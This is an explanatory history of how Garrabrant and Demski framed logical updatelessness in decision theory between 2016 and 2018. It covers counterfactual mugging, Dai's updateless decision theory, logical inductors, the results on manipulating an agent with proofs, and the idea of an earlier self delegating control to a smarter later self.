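# Logical updatelessness: how Garrabrant and Demski posed the problem, 2016 to 2018

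## Updateless decisions and facts of mathematics

Logical updatelessness is an open problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. An updateless agent acts on the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Decision theorists understand fairly well how such an agent behaves when it learns the result of a coin toss, but much less well how it behaves when it learns the result of a calculation, such as a distant digit of pi. The agent could in principle have calculated that digit at any time, and the digit could never have been different.

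Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski gave the problem its present form between 2016 and 2018. Both became researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the theory of artificial agents. They posted on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small technical site run by MIRI, and on LessWrong, a larger community blog about reasoning and AI. Their survey *Embedded Agency* (2019), first posted in 2018, describes what nobody yet understands about building an agent that has to learn about the world while being part of it. The ideas behind the problem are older, and most date from 2009.

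### A coin toss and a policy

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can reliably predict what anyone would do, tells a person that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the person for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if it predicted that they would pay the $100 on tails. The decision has no other consequences, and Nesov adds that the two will never meet again, so the person has no reputation to protect.

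| | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuses when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being an agent who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing, because the agent could receive the $10,000 only if the coin landed heads. An agent that updates in the usual way assigns heads a probability of zero once it learns the result, so it refuses to pay.

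The two rows of the table are policies, functions that assign an action to each thing the agent might observe. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent finds the best policy without taking its observations into account, then applies that policy to them. Dai pictured the agent as a program that receives a string of memories and sense data and returns an output. The agent also has a list of other programs, each of which represents a way the world might run and calls the agent as it runs. The agent chooses its output by considering the results across the whole list.

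Counterfactual mugging is Dai's first worked example. The agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both branches. The difference is again $4,950. The UDT agent still counts both branches after hearing how the coin landed, so it pays.

Dai repaired one flaw the following year. His first version picked the best output for the input at hand, and this can go wrong when two copies of an agent must coordinate. Suppose one copy hears "you are number 1", the other hears "you are number 2", and they win only if they press different buttons. Neither copy can settle its own move without also settling the other's. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the repaired version in one line:

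f* = argmax_f Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f ranges over the available policies and E over the possible histories of the world-programs. U(E) is the value the agent places on history E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent's policy is f. The agent uses the observation X only at the end, when it takes the action f*(X).

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. Another of Dai's examples is an urn with five red and five white balls, where the agent must state the probability of red before each draw and gets a better score for better forecasts. The best policy is to say 5/10 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn, as an ordinary Bayesian would. The two approaches differ when an agent's choice on one branch affects its payoff on another, usually because somebody is predicting that choice.

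Much depends on the probabilities in the sum. A reader of Nesov's post invented a rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega is p and the chance of meeting Omega is 1 − p, the paying policy is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and the refusing policy 10,000 × p, so refusing is better when p is above about 0.33. Nesov's story excludes No-mega by stipulation. A real UDT agent would need a prior (a set of starting probabilities) for such beings, and its policy would be no better than that prior.

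### Binding oneself in advance

Suppose an agent that updates in the ordinary way hears about Omega's game the day before. Nesov points out that it could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. On tails it would then pay the $100 to avoid the larger loss. Omega would foresee this, so the agent would have secured the expected gain of $4,950. If the agent could rewrite its own program, it would not need the contract, since it could program itself to pay.

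So the updating agent would choose to replace its own way of deciding. An agent that would not choose to do this is called reflectively stable. UDT is reflectively stable in this game because the agent already follows the policy it would have bound itself to. UDT also handles Nesov's own version of the game, in which the agent first hears of the offer after the coin has landed and so cannot bind itself in advance.

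Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give a less whimsical case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher can predict what an AI trading agent will do, and he has a virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it wires him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure of being paid. An agent that considers only the effects of its action will pay once the virus is out, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher predicts this, so he releases the virus. If he predicted that the agent would refuse, he would not release it. Soares and Fallenstein are interested in AI design, and want to know why anyone should expect a decision procedure to work in situations its programmers never imagined.

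Not everyone accepts that an agent has a reason to pay today because it wishes it had committed yesterday to paying. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists think it rational to betray even an exact copy of oneself in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because one's own act does not cause the copy's. Nesov himself wavered about whether a human should give Omega the money. The objection is weaker for someone designing an agent, because a designer does choose before the coin is tossed.

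### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009) replaces the coin toss in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would pay if it were even. A mathematical fact used this way is called a logical coin.

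Textbook probability theory does not allow such a coin. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must then be certain of every theorem, including the theorem that this digit is 8. The assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs is called logical omniscience. A logically omniscient Bayesian gives "even" a probability of 1 from the start, so it never values the gamble at $4,950.

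Real agents have limited computing time, so one that has not calculated the digit, and has no quick way to, can sensibly bet on it at even odds. This is logical uncertainty, which means being unsure what follows from things one already knows because one lacks the time to compute it. Dai had seen that his theory needed an account of logical uncertainty. He called this an open problem and used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies the probabilities. This subroutine is the M in McAllister's formula. The difficulty lies entirely in M, because UDT stops the agent from updating on its input X but leaves open whether M may keep improving as the agent thinks.

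In 2016 Garrabrant and several colleagues at MIRI published an algorithm that solves much of the problem Dai had left open. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, runs a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. Betting algorithms trade the shares, and each day's price serves as that day's probability, while a theorem-prover keeps adding to the list of proved sentences. The inductor sets its prices so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of a provable sentence therefore climbs towards $1. Prices improve with more computing time, and they can become sensible well before a proof is found. If a digit is too remote to calculate and the traders can find no pattern, the sentence saying it is even should trade at around 50 cents.

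The logical coin also raises a problem for Omega's prediction that the ordinary coin does not. Take the 10,001st digit, which is 5, so that Omega is now the one who may have to pay. Suppose an agent calculates the digit and hands over $100 only if it is odd. If Omega predicts by running this agent, the simulated agent will find that the digit is odd and hand over the money. The real agent then collects $10,000, although it would refuse to pay on an even digit. Nesov prevents this by having Omega edit the agent's program. Omega finds the step that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces its result with "false", and watches what the altered program does. The altered program keeps its $100, so Omega does not pay the agent.

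A reply under the post asks whether Omega, if it can ask what the agent would do were the 10,001st digit even, can also ask what the agent would do were 1 even. There may be no fact of the matter, only an answer that depends on how someone happened to write Omega. The reply offers a cleaner version in which Omega predicts what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, which just means running the agent on that input. But an agent that checks the claim would find that it is false.

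Dai suggested another reading, in which Omega tampers with copies of the agent. An agent whose own calculation gives "even" then cannot be sure that it is not one of those copies, so it should act as though it did not know the digit. The agent can do this without believing that mathematics might have turned out differently. It therefore pays the $100, but the argument depends on Omega's methods.

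### Slepnev's question

Vladimir Slepnev avoided most of this with a formulation based on a bargaining problem of Dai's. An AI that wants paperclips has gained control of a universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, an AI that wants staples would have gained control instead. Either AI, if in control, could make 10²⁰ of the other's product but only 10¹⁰ of its own. Before knowing the digit, both would have agreed that whichever gained control should make the other's product. The question is whether the winner should honour that deal after checking the digit.

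In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Slepnev reduces this to an AI writing its successor. The AI cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi. The successor will have all the computing power it needs, will face counterfactual mugging with that digit as the coin, and will pass its winnings back to the AI. The AI decides only whether the successor pays if asked. Choosing "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI that considers odd and even equally likely will take that bet, so it will write a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even.

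An AI deciding for its own future self is in the same position. Slepnev concluded that reflective stability seems to force an agent to keep a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it still uses for such decisions after learning that they are wrong. He found this startling. The digit may be as obvious to the later agent as 2 + 2 = 4, yet the agent would give money away for the sake of a world in which 2 + 2 equals something else.

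Two of the replies he received still matter. One was that whether to pay depends on how hard the fact is to work out for the agent making the commitment. If the coin were the statement 1 = 1, the earlier agent would already have known the answer and would never have taken the bet, so the later agent would not be obliged to pay. The other reply was that a UDT agent learns from an ordinary observation where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas a mathematical discovery changes what the agent thinks the collection contains. UDT judges policies across the whole collection, which assumes that the collection stays fixed. The commenter thought the problem broke that assumption, and leaned towards not paying.

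An agent cannot avoid this problem simply by declining to do mathematics. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) contains the requirement that makes the problem hard: the agent should pay in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, but calculate the same digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. Calculation is almost always useful, so the agent needs a way to tell which results to ignore when choosing a policy.

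Demski took up the question in February 2016. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), he credits Slepnev's post with the essential idea, then builds his own logical prior. He compares two agents that both use UDT. The "smart" agent already knows the digit, counts only the worlds consistent with it, and turns Omega down. The "dumb" agent does not know the digit and pays. Becoming smart would mean giving up a gamble worth $4,950 by its own estimate, so it prefers to stay dumb. Demski concludes that any UDT-like agent whose beliefs improve as it proves more theorems will make conflicting decisions at different times.

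Logical inductors, which appeared later that year, improve in this way. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 while "even" trades at 50 cents, but −$100 once the price reaches $1. An agent that reruns UDT each day with the latest prices will drop its original policy after further thinking, even though it has observed nothing new about the world. If its earlier self foresaw this, it would want some control over its better-informed later self, which is a case of what Garrabrant and Demski call robust delegation.

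## What it means not to update on a computation

### A prior that leaves the theorems out

An agent whose policy changes every time it proves a theorem needs a fixed standard for judging policies. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski looked for a "logically ignorant" prior that the agent could return to whenever it chose a policy, however much mathematics it had done. Such a prior has to give some weight to impossible worlds, including ones where the millionth digit of pi is different. It cannot give every sentence a probability of ½, because the agent would not know how one fact bears on another and could not predict the results of any policy.

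Demski also wanted a prior under which, if nobody is predicting or simulating the agent, the policy that looks best from a position of ignorance is to act on whatever proofs turn up. He partly achieved this with a condition on how the prior responds to proofs. Before a theorem-prover shows that exactly one of three sentences is true, the agent's probabilities for them might add up to 0.7 or 1.4. Once the agent conditions on the statement that this is provable, the probabilities must add up to 1. Demski calls this a naturalistic logical update because a proof counts equally whether it comes from the agent's own theorem-prover or from one on somebody else's computer.

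Demski then built a prior that meets the condition. The procedure draws sentences at random, one at a time, from a distribution that gives every sentence a nonzero chance. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept and discards the rest. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the procedure eventually keeps it. No program can check consistency with all of arithmetic, so Demski checks it only against a much weaker logic of provability, where a program can always find the answer. That logic includes the principle that whatever is provable is true, which is why conditioning on provability has the right effect.

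### Misleading an agent with true theorems

Demski had left open whether the probabilities would settle as proofs came in. Within a few months he showed that they need not. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), he proves that a "troll" who chooses which valid proofs to show the agent, and in what order, can push its probability for a wide range of sentences up or down at will.

The simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, concerns an agent that updates directly on theorems. Suppose the agent has neither proved nor refuted a sentence x and gives it probability ½. There must be some theorem t that the agent considers at most 50% likely given x. Otherwise, the agent's probabilities could be used to mechanically distinguish provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do.

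The troll now shows the agent a proof of "if x, then t", which holds because t is a theorem. The proof rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half the probability of x, but no case where x is false. The odds on x therefore drop from 1:1 to 1:2 or lower. The troll then finds another suitable theorem and at least halves the odds again. After ten rounds, the probability of x is below one in a thousand. The troll can raise the probability again by doing the same to "not x".

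Something milder happens to human mathematicians. The Banach–Tarski paradox is a theorem that one can divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them as two balls of the original size. Demski notes that someone who learns that this follows from the axiom of choice may come to believe the axiom a little less.

Demski's own prior conditions on provability. This changes which sentences a troll can manipulate but does not stop the manipulation. Demski worried less about hostile trolls than about an agent that misleads itself by looking for proofs in an unlucky order. His follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketches a result that suggests trolling is fairly easy. The result rules out some of the ways an agent might try to protect itself by expecting a troll and discounting what it is shown.

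Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (January 2018) described one answer, a prior due to Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat keeps the random drawing of sentences but treats their order as the order in which the agent will learn them. When a proof arrives, the agent conditions both on the sentence being true and on its having come next. Any undecided sentence might come next, so its probability can never fall below its chance of coming up in a single draw. A similar limit stops it from rising too close to 1. The probabilities also converge to the same values whatever the order of the proofs.

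These limits give most sentences little protection. A commenter under *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that the sentences' chances of being picked in a single draw sum to 1, so only finitely many can have a floor above one in a million, or any other positive number. A troll could still move the probabilities of the rest between almost 0 and almost 1.

In June 2016, Demski had already dropped one of the assumptions that led him to Bayesian updates on proofs. He had required the earlier self's conditional probabilities to match whatever the later self would believe after seeing each proof. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he argued that planning requires only trust. If the earlier self learned that its later self would give a sentence a probability of 80%, it should be willing to use 80% too. It can trust its later self even if it can't predict how that self will react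 to a proof, which may take more computing than it can do. Demski suggested that the ignorant prior could then be very simple, as long as it trusted a very good method of learning mathematics.

### Pi without the axioms

Three months later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented such a method, the logical inductor. Within days, Garrabrant proposed a variant, the universal inductor, as a basis for a logical version of UDT. Unlike a logical inductor, a universal inductor receives no theorems. Its market trades in claims about an infinite string of 0s and 1s. At every stage, its prices form a proper probability distribution over such strings, whereas a logical inductor guarantees a proper distribution only in the limit.

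To get mathematics out of it, one lets each place in the string stand for a sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and conditions on the places that the known theorems settle. Conditioning on theorems of arithmetic turns it into a logical inductor for arithmetic, and the same method works for set theory. This seemed to be what an updateless agent needed, because all the mathematics appeared to enter through the conditioning. An agent that left the conditioning out should therefore be in the state it was in before it learned any mathematics.

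On 3 November 2016, Garrabrant described an attempt to build the agent and explained why it fails. His design has a deductive part, which produces a list of logical facts, and a decision part, which has no access to that list. The decision part uses the unconditioned inductor to estimate the utility of every policy that assigns an action to each list the deductive part might produce, and it picks the best one. The agent then applies that policy to the actual list, so theorems play the role that observations play in Dai's theory.

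The problem is that a universal inductor favours strings that a short program can print, and a short program can print the digits of pi endlessly. A string that matches pi for a million digits and then departs from it needs a longer program, because the program must also specify where the string departs and what follows. So if a string has begun like pi, an inductor that has run for long enough will give nearly all its probability to the string continuing as pi. Its probabilities therefore reflect the later digits of pi even though it was given no axioms.

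That is enough to make the agent fail counterfactual mugging. Let q be the inductor's probability that the digit is odd, the case in which Omega pays out. A policy of paying when asked has an expected value of 10,000q − 100(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above about 0.0099. Once the inductor lowers q below that, the agent refuses to pay, even though it has not conditioned on anything.

Garrabrant concluded that universal induction models uncertainty about which theory one is in, whereas the problem calls for a model of uncertainty about the output of a computation. An agent may be unsure whether the axiom of choice is true, and no amount of calculation from the other standard axioms will settle it. But pi has the same digits whether or not the axiom holds, and an agent is unsure of the millionth digit only because it hasn't had time to calculate it. Garrabrant kept the term "logical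 updatelessness" for the computational case, in which an agent chooses its policy without taking into account the results of computations that it can or will carry out. He thought updatelessness about the choice of theory was mostly a distraction. He had a similar view of early work on logical uncertainty, which assigned probabilities to complete theories (those that prove or disprove every sentence).

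A commenter defended the older work, writing that nobody had cared about complete theories for their own sake. The point, according to the commenter, was to ask what a halting oracle would output, because this might be a useful analogy for asking what a long computation will output. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The commenter agreed that it was time to move on, so the two disagreed more about the value of past research than about the problem itself. The analogy fails where it matters for decisions, because a long computation eventually finishes and the agent then has to decide whether its policy should change.

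### Learning a fact and caring about a world

In the following months, Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* offered an explanation of why learning a logical fact is so disruptive. It treats an updating agent's refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging as a change in what the agent cares about, because once the agent has seen tails, it will give up nothing for the heads world. The earlier and later agents have different goals in practice, so the earlier one wants to restrict what the later one can do.

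Benson-Tilsen doubts that an agent's values can be separated neatly enough from its beliefs to say that only the beliefs changed. An agent's observations always fit many possible worlds, so it has to decide how to weigh effects in one world against effects in another. Those weights govern its choices whether we call them probabilities or values. The same applies to mathematics, except that some of the worlds the agent gives weight to were never possible. An agent with limited computing time must give some weight to worlds where the digit is odd, and it drops that weight when it computes the digit and finds it even.

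Benson-Tilsen asks for a "thin" logical prior that would keep the weights fixed. Computing the prior for longer must not add new logical facts to it. The prior must still be good enough to predict the consequences of policies, and the agent must still be able to use the results of its computations, since the world is too complicated to handle otherwise. These requirements are hard to satisfy together because working out a policy's consequences takes computation, which produces logical facts.

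The prior may contain some mathematics from the start. Those facts cause no instability because the agent never valued the worlds where they are false, as in the reply to Slepnev about 1 = 1. The conflict between the earlier and later agent comes from new facts.

Logical inductors fail the test because their trading algorithms learn facts that the inductor was not conditioned on. Benson-Tilsen's example is a universal inductor conditioned on the first digits of pi. At an early stage, it can do no better than assign a probability of about ½ to some very distant binary digit. At a much later stage, with the same conditioning, the probability is close to 0 or 1, because the traders have had time to calculate the digit. There is also no way to find out from the later inductor what its probability would have been if the calculation had come out differently.

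Benson-Tilsen recalls that Paul Christiano had suggested a "small" prior that the agent computes once and then uses to decide what to compute next. Such an agent would probably be reflectively stable, but only in a rather trivial sense. Its designers could say only that it does whatever seemed best at one early moment, which leaves them little to analyse.

One commenter thought the hidden learning mattered more for the reliability of the inductor's beliefs than for decision theory. Another was interested in the decision problem because of the puzzle of how a measure of what one cares about could change, and wondered whether maximising expected utility might be the wrong idea. Benson-Tilsen suggests that what counts as a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgement, in which case mathematics alone could not settle the question.

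### The hidden bit

Garrabrant gave the most exact version of the problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (17 April 2017). One obstacle is that an agent cannot observe the results of actions it does not take. The other is that nobody knows how to make an agent updateless about computations, and he builds a small game to show why this matters.

The agent takes either 5 or 10. There is a bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows when it chooses. A predictor with far more computing power than the agent does not know b. The agent's payoff is

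U = (A + 100 · b · Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000

Here A is the number the agent takes, and Q(A = 5 | b = 0) is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the 5 if b is 0. Ignoring the division by 1,000, the agent always receives the number it takes. If b is 1, it also receives up to 100, depending on the predictor's estimate of what it would have done had b been 0. This is counterfactual mugging with different stakes, in which the agent gives up 5 points when b is 0 to gain 100 when b is 1.

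With a perfectly accurate predictor, the four possible policies have these payoffs:

| Policy | If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 if b = 0, 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take 10 if b = 0, 5 if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

Being updateless about a fact is different from ignoring it, as with the balls in Dai's urn. The best policy here uses the bit b. An agent that never looked at b could get 0.055 by always taking the 5, but one that looks and still follows the best policy gets 0.0575.

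An agent that updates on b does far worse than either. If b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0, which the agent can no longer control, so it takes the 10 for the extra 0.005. If b is 0, the bonus is multiplied by zero, so the prediction does not affect the agent's payoff and it also takes the 10. The predictor foresees this, Q(A = 5 | b = 0) falls to nearly zero, and the agent averages about 0.010. The agent will not learn from experience to take the 5, because whenever b is 0 and it tries the 5, it sees only a payoff of 0.005 where it could have had 0.010.

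Garrabrant sets the game up as an endless series of rounds, with one logical inductor for the agent and another for the predictor. The agent's inductor receives each bit in time for its round, while the predictor's inductor receives it only after a very long delay. He also assumes that the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if given a false value of b. Readers of Nesov's post had asked whether there is any fact of the matter about what an agent would do in such a case, and Garrabrant assumes that there is.

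The bits are sentences that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor disprove, with truth values drawn at random, so b is more like a coin toss than a digit of pi. But the agent receives b through the channel that normally delivers theorems, and the traders can bet on it as they would on any theorem, so the prices come to reflect it in the same way.

Garrabrant compares this with a version in which the agent does not know b either. He writes that the agent would then settle on almost always taking the 10, but he seems to have meant the 5. He reasons in the same sentence that trying the 5 brings a reward and trying the 10 brings a penalty, and a little later he says that an agent that does not yet know b might want to commit to the 5. An agent that does not know b must do the same thing in both cases, so a powerful predictor's forecast follows its actual choice. Taking the 5 then yields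 0.055 on average, and taking the 10 yields 0.010.

He admits that the game may seem contrived, but thinks the pattern behind it is very common. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even if it hurts them socially, so that refusing wouldn't reveal anything if they did have one. He says poker is all about this. A player who raises only on strong hands reveals their strength by raising, so it is better to raise on some weak hands too. In both cases one person has seen something that another has not, and ordinary UDT can handle that. The examples make the structure of the game familiar, but they are not evidence that such situations often arise with the results of computations.

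Of his reasons, Garrabrant gives most weight to reflective stability. Before the agent learns b, it can foresee that it will take the 10 whatever b turns out to be, and so forgo most of the available payoff. It would therefore rather rewrite itself to use a different decision theory. Garrabrant considers this a bad sign for any decision theory, even if the situation is only hypothetical. He considers it especially bad for anyone hoping to understand what the agent will do, since the agent may end up using a different theory from the one they analysed.

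A Bayesian agent can go back to its prior, in which b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, compare the four policies in the table, and pick the third. It can do this because its beliefs consist of a prior plus a record of evidence, and it can set the evidence aside. The prices in a logical inductor cannot be separated in this way. They reflect the gains and losses of many trading algorithms, each of which has used whatever facts it could find, so there is no single step at which b entered and could be removed. The agent could use the prices from an earlier day, before b had affected them, but those prices would also be less accurate on every other question, including what each policy would lead to.

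## An earlier self that hands control to a smarter later self

### Choosing a program to run later

An agent is a computation, so it cannot choose a policy while ignoring every computation. Soon after his attempt with universal inductors failed, Garrabrant suggested giving the part of the agent that chooses the policy a small, fixed amount of computing time. That part may use anything it can work out in that time. Facts that take longer to work out count as observations, and the policy specifies how to act on them.

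A policy usually takes the form of a list, such as "if the digit is even, pay; if it is odd, take the money". If the digit is a digit of pi, the agent can replace the list with a program that calculates the digit and then acts. It could not do this with a coin toss, because no program can calculate how a coin landed. Any program can also be turned into a policy, because its output is the result of a computation and the policy can be "do whatever this program outputs". Choosing a policy over the results of computations therefore amounts to choosing one program to run later, when the agent has more computing time.

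Garrabrant connected this with what he and others called "son of X", meaning whatever an agent using decision theory X would turn itself into if it could. His example uses causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent considers only what its action will cause. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a small prize in an open one. Once the boxes are in place, a CDT agent takes both, since its choice cannot change what they contain. But a CDT agent that hears of the game before being examined by the predictor will rewrite itself into son of CDT, an agent that leaves the small prize, because the rewriting causes the predictor to fill the closed box.

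Any limited agent that gains computing time and can rewrite itself chooses the program its later self will run using only what it can work out today. The later self is logically updateless because it follows a policy that its earlier self chose without the harder results, which it could not yet work out. The later self is also the agent that the earlier one turned itself into, so Garrabrant concludes that logically updateless X and son of X are the same thing, at least where computing resources accumulate over time. X is still unspecified, since it is whatever procedure the limited self uses to pick the program.

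This defines a logically updateless agent but doesn't describe how it behaves. Garrabrant had two complaints about "son of" agents. They are opaque, because one has to work out what X would turn into and then what that agent would do. They are also unmotivated, because anyone with a good reason to like son of X would have given it its own name. If logical updatelessness is the same idea as "son of", both complaints apply to it.

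One commenter, whose research agenda was separate from MIRI's, asked why the opacity should matter. The commenter argued that we should trust X's decision to replace itself if we trust its decisions in general, and that we are in trouble anyway if we don't. The commenter agreed that son of X was unsatisfying to think about, but did not see why this made building X a problem. Decision theory also seemed less urgent to the commenter than other AI safety problems, which looked more dangerous and easier to make progress on.

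The reply works only if X is good at choosing successors, and CDT shows how a theory's own standards can lead it to choose badly. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that rewrites itself still ignores possibilities outside the future of the rewrite. Son of CDT will leave the small prize behind if the predictor examines it after the rewrite, but has no reason to if the predictor examined it the day before. X can therefore make a decision it considers excellent and still pass its mistakes on to its successor.

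The same commenter doubted that the versions of an agent should coordinate by sharing a decision procedure, since they have different amounts of computing time and different problems to solve. Perhaps, the commenter suggested, the versions should share only a fixed definition of what they value, and otherwise cooperate as unrelated agents would. The commenter admitted to being "utterly confused" about how to define such values, and someone who replied questioned whether anyone knows that unrelated agents can cooperate so widely.

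### The delegation argument

On 27 October 2017, Garrabrant restated the difficulty in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*. In robust delegation, which he had first called "subagent alignment", a limited agent tries to get a more powerful one to do what it wants. The limited agent starts in control because it designs the other, but it may have trouble keeping control. Usually the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI. His examples include value learning, in which an AI has to learn what people want, and corrigibility, in which an AI lets people correct it.

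He starts from the premise that updatelessness is basically the only known way to make an agent reflectively stable. This describes what researchers had found by 2017, so it does not rule out other methods.

He then considers the toy models in which people know how to define updatelessness. The agent in these models is logically omniscient and learns only by observing the world, so it never becomes more capable than it is at the first moment. One can therefore treat the agent at the beginning of time as the only agent. It picks a policy, and its later selves follow that policy without having to think.

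With logical uncertainty, the later selves are smarter than the first because they have done mathematics that the first had no time to do. The first self cannot hold a policy that covers every way those computations might turn out, so it has to choose a complicated program and let it run. Garrabrant concludes that updatelessness about observations is easy because the first self defers to a simple policy it understands, while updatelessness about logic is hard because the first self defers to a more powerful agent it does not understand.

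Garrabrant ends by saying that any solution must rule out conflict between what an agent's past self wants and what its future self wants, since a reflectively stable agent can never have such a conflict. He thinks this requires a single agent at the centre of control across all time. That centre must be simple enough for the agent to follow at the start, when it can do very little. Much later, the agent must still follow it and use all its new abilities on the centre's behalf.

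The demand for a single centre is open to doubt. One later writer accepts that an expected-value maximiser can guarantee its own stability only by being completely updateless and keeping one prior forever. But the writer thinks real agents are more like collections of heuristics that survived selection. They may be updateless only in some situations, as when people insist on punishing a wrong even though punishment cannot undo it.

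### How large a policy is

Garrabrant calls the policy in the empirical case simple. One way to test this is to count the possible policies. An agent that makes n yes-or-no observations and then takes one of two actions could see any of 2ⁿ histories. A policy picks an action for each history, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) policies.

| Observations | Possible histories | Possible policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
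| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

With ten observations, an agent could easily write down a policy as a table of 1,024 entries, but no physical agent could compare every policy. With 300 observations, a single table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A limited agent would have to choose a short program, and might not know what that program would do in most cases. So a limited agent can face Garrabrant's difficulty even with no uncertainty about mathematics. The first self in his toy models avoids this difficulty only because it has unlimited computing power.

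A later post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, argues that if an agent could think through every possible commitment near the start of its existence, it could make them all then. It needs UDT later because it could not think of them all, which suggests that UDT was about limited computation from the beginning.

Some of Garrabrant's contrast survives. In the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Liam Donovan asked why an updateless agent has to think everything through in advance, rather than make a general commitment to follow UDT and work out what UDT recommends when a decision comes up. Demski replied that the agent could do this, but that it would need a specific prior, already written down, with which to evaluate everything. He added that a Bayesian prior has to list all the possibilities explicitly, which an agent smaller than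 its world cannot do.

If an agent had such a prior for ordinary observations, Donovan's suggestion would help a great deal. The agent could keep the prior fixed and use its later computing time to find out what the prior recommends. But when the uncertain fact is a digit of pi, the same computing time may reveal the digit. The agent then needs a way to think harder about what its earlier self would have wanted without using what the extra thinking uncovers. Giving the first self unlimited computing power would not help either, since it would already know the digit.

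### Alice's card and the foresight of the earlier self

*Embedded Agency* lists logical updatelessness among the open problems of decision theory. It defines the problem as how to combine Dai's UDT, which assumes a Bayesian agent, with logical uncertainty, which is much less Bayesian. Robust delegation has its own chapter, but Demski and Garrabrant stress that the chapters describe parts of one problem.

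They explain the appeal of updatelessness with a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that it is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. If Bob believes the card is High with probability q, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p = q, so he does best to state his honest belief.

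Suppose Alice sees a Low card. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, so if she is someone who shows Low cards, he will know that a hidden card is High.

| Alice's policy | Loss if Low | Loss if High | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a Low card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Before the deal, Alice would like to commit to hiding her card. Once she holds a Low card, hiding it costs her 25¢ and gains her nothing, so an agent that updates will show it, while an agent using UDT will still hide it. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, since Alice gives up 25¢ in one case to save 75¢ in the other. Her card is an ordinary observation, so the game supports updatelessness in general but does not raise the problem of logical updatelessness, as Garrabrant's similar hidden-bit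 game does.

The survey adds that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. A Bayesian agent can do this because its prior already contains all the possibilities. A realistic agent has to think of new ones as it goes, so its earlier self does not know enough to make all the decisions. This is a wider problem than lacking the time to calculate a digit, because the earlier self may never have thought of the question.

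The chapter on robust delegation returns to the number of possible policies. If A is the set of actions and O the set of observations, UDT searches all |A|^|O| functions from O to A, the same count as in the table of histories and policies. The earlier, smaller self is supposed to do this search. The blog version, MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018), says only, "This seems bad." A footnote in the longer text cites Garrabrant's 2017 post, but the passage itself does not distinguish logical observations from empirical ones. It treats the search as a difficulty for any kind of updatelessness, which fits the count better than the 2017 contrast does.

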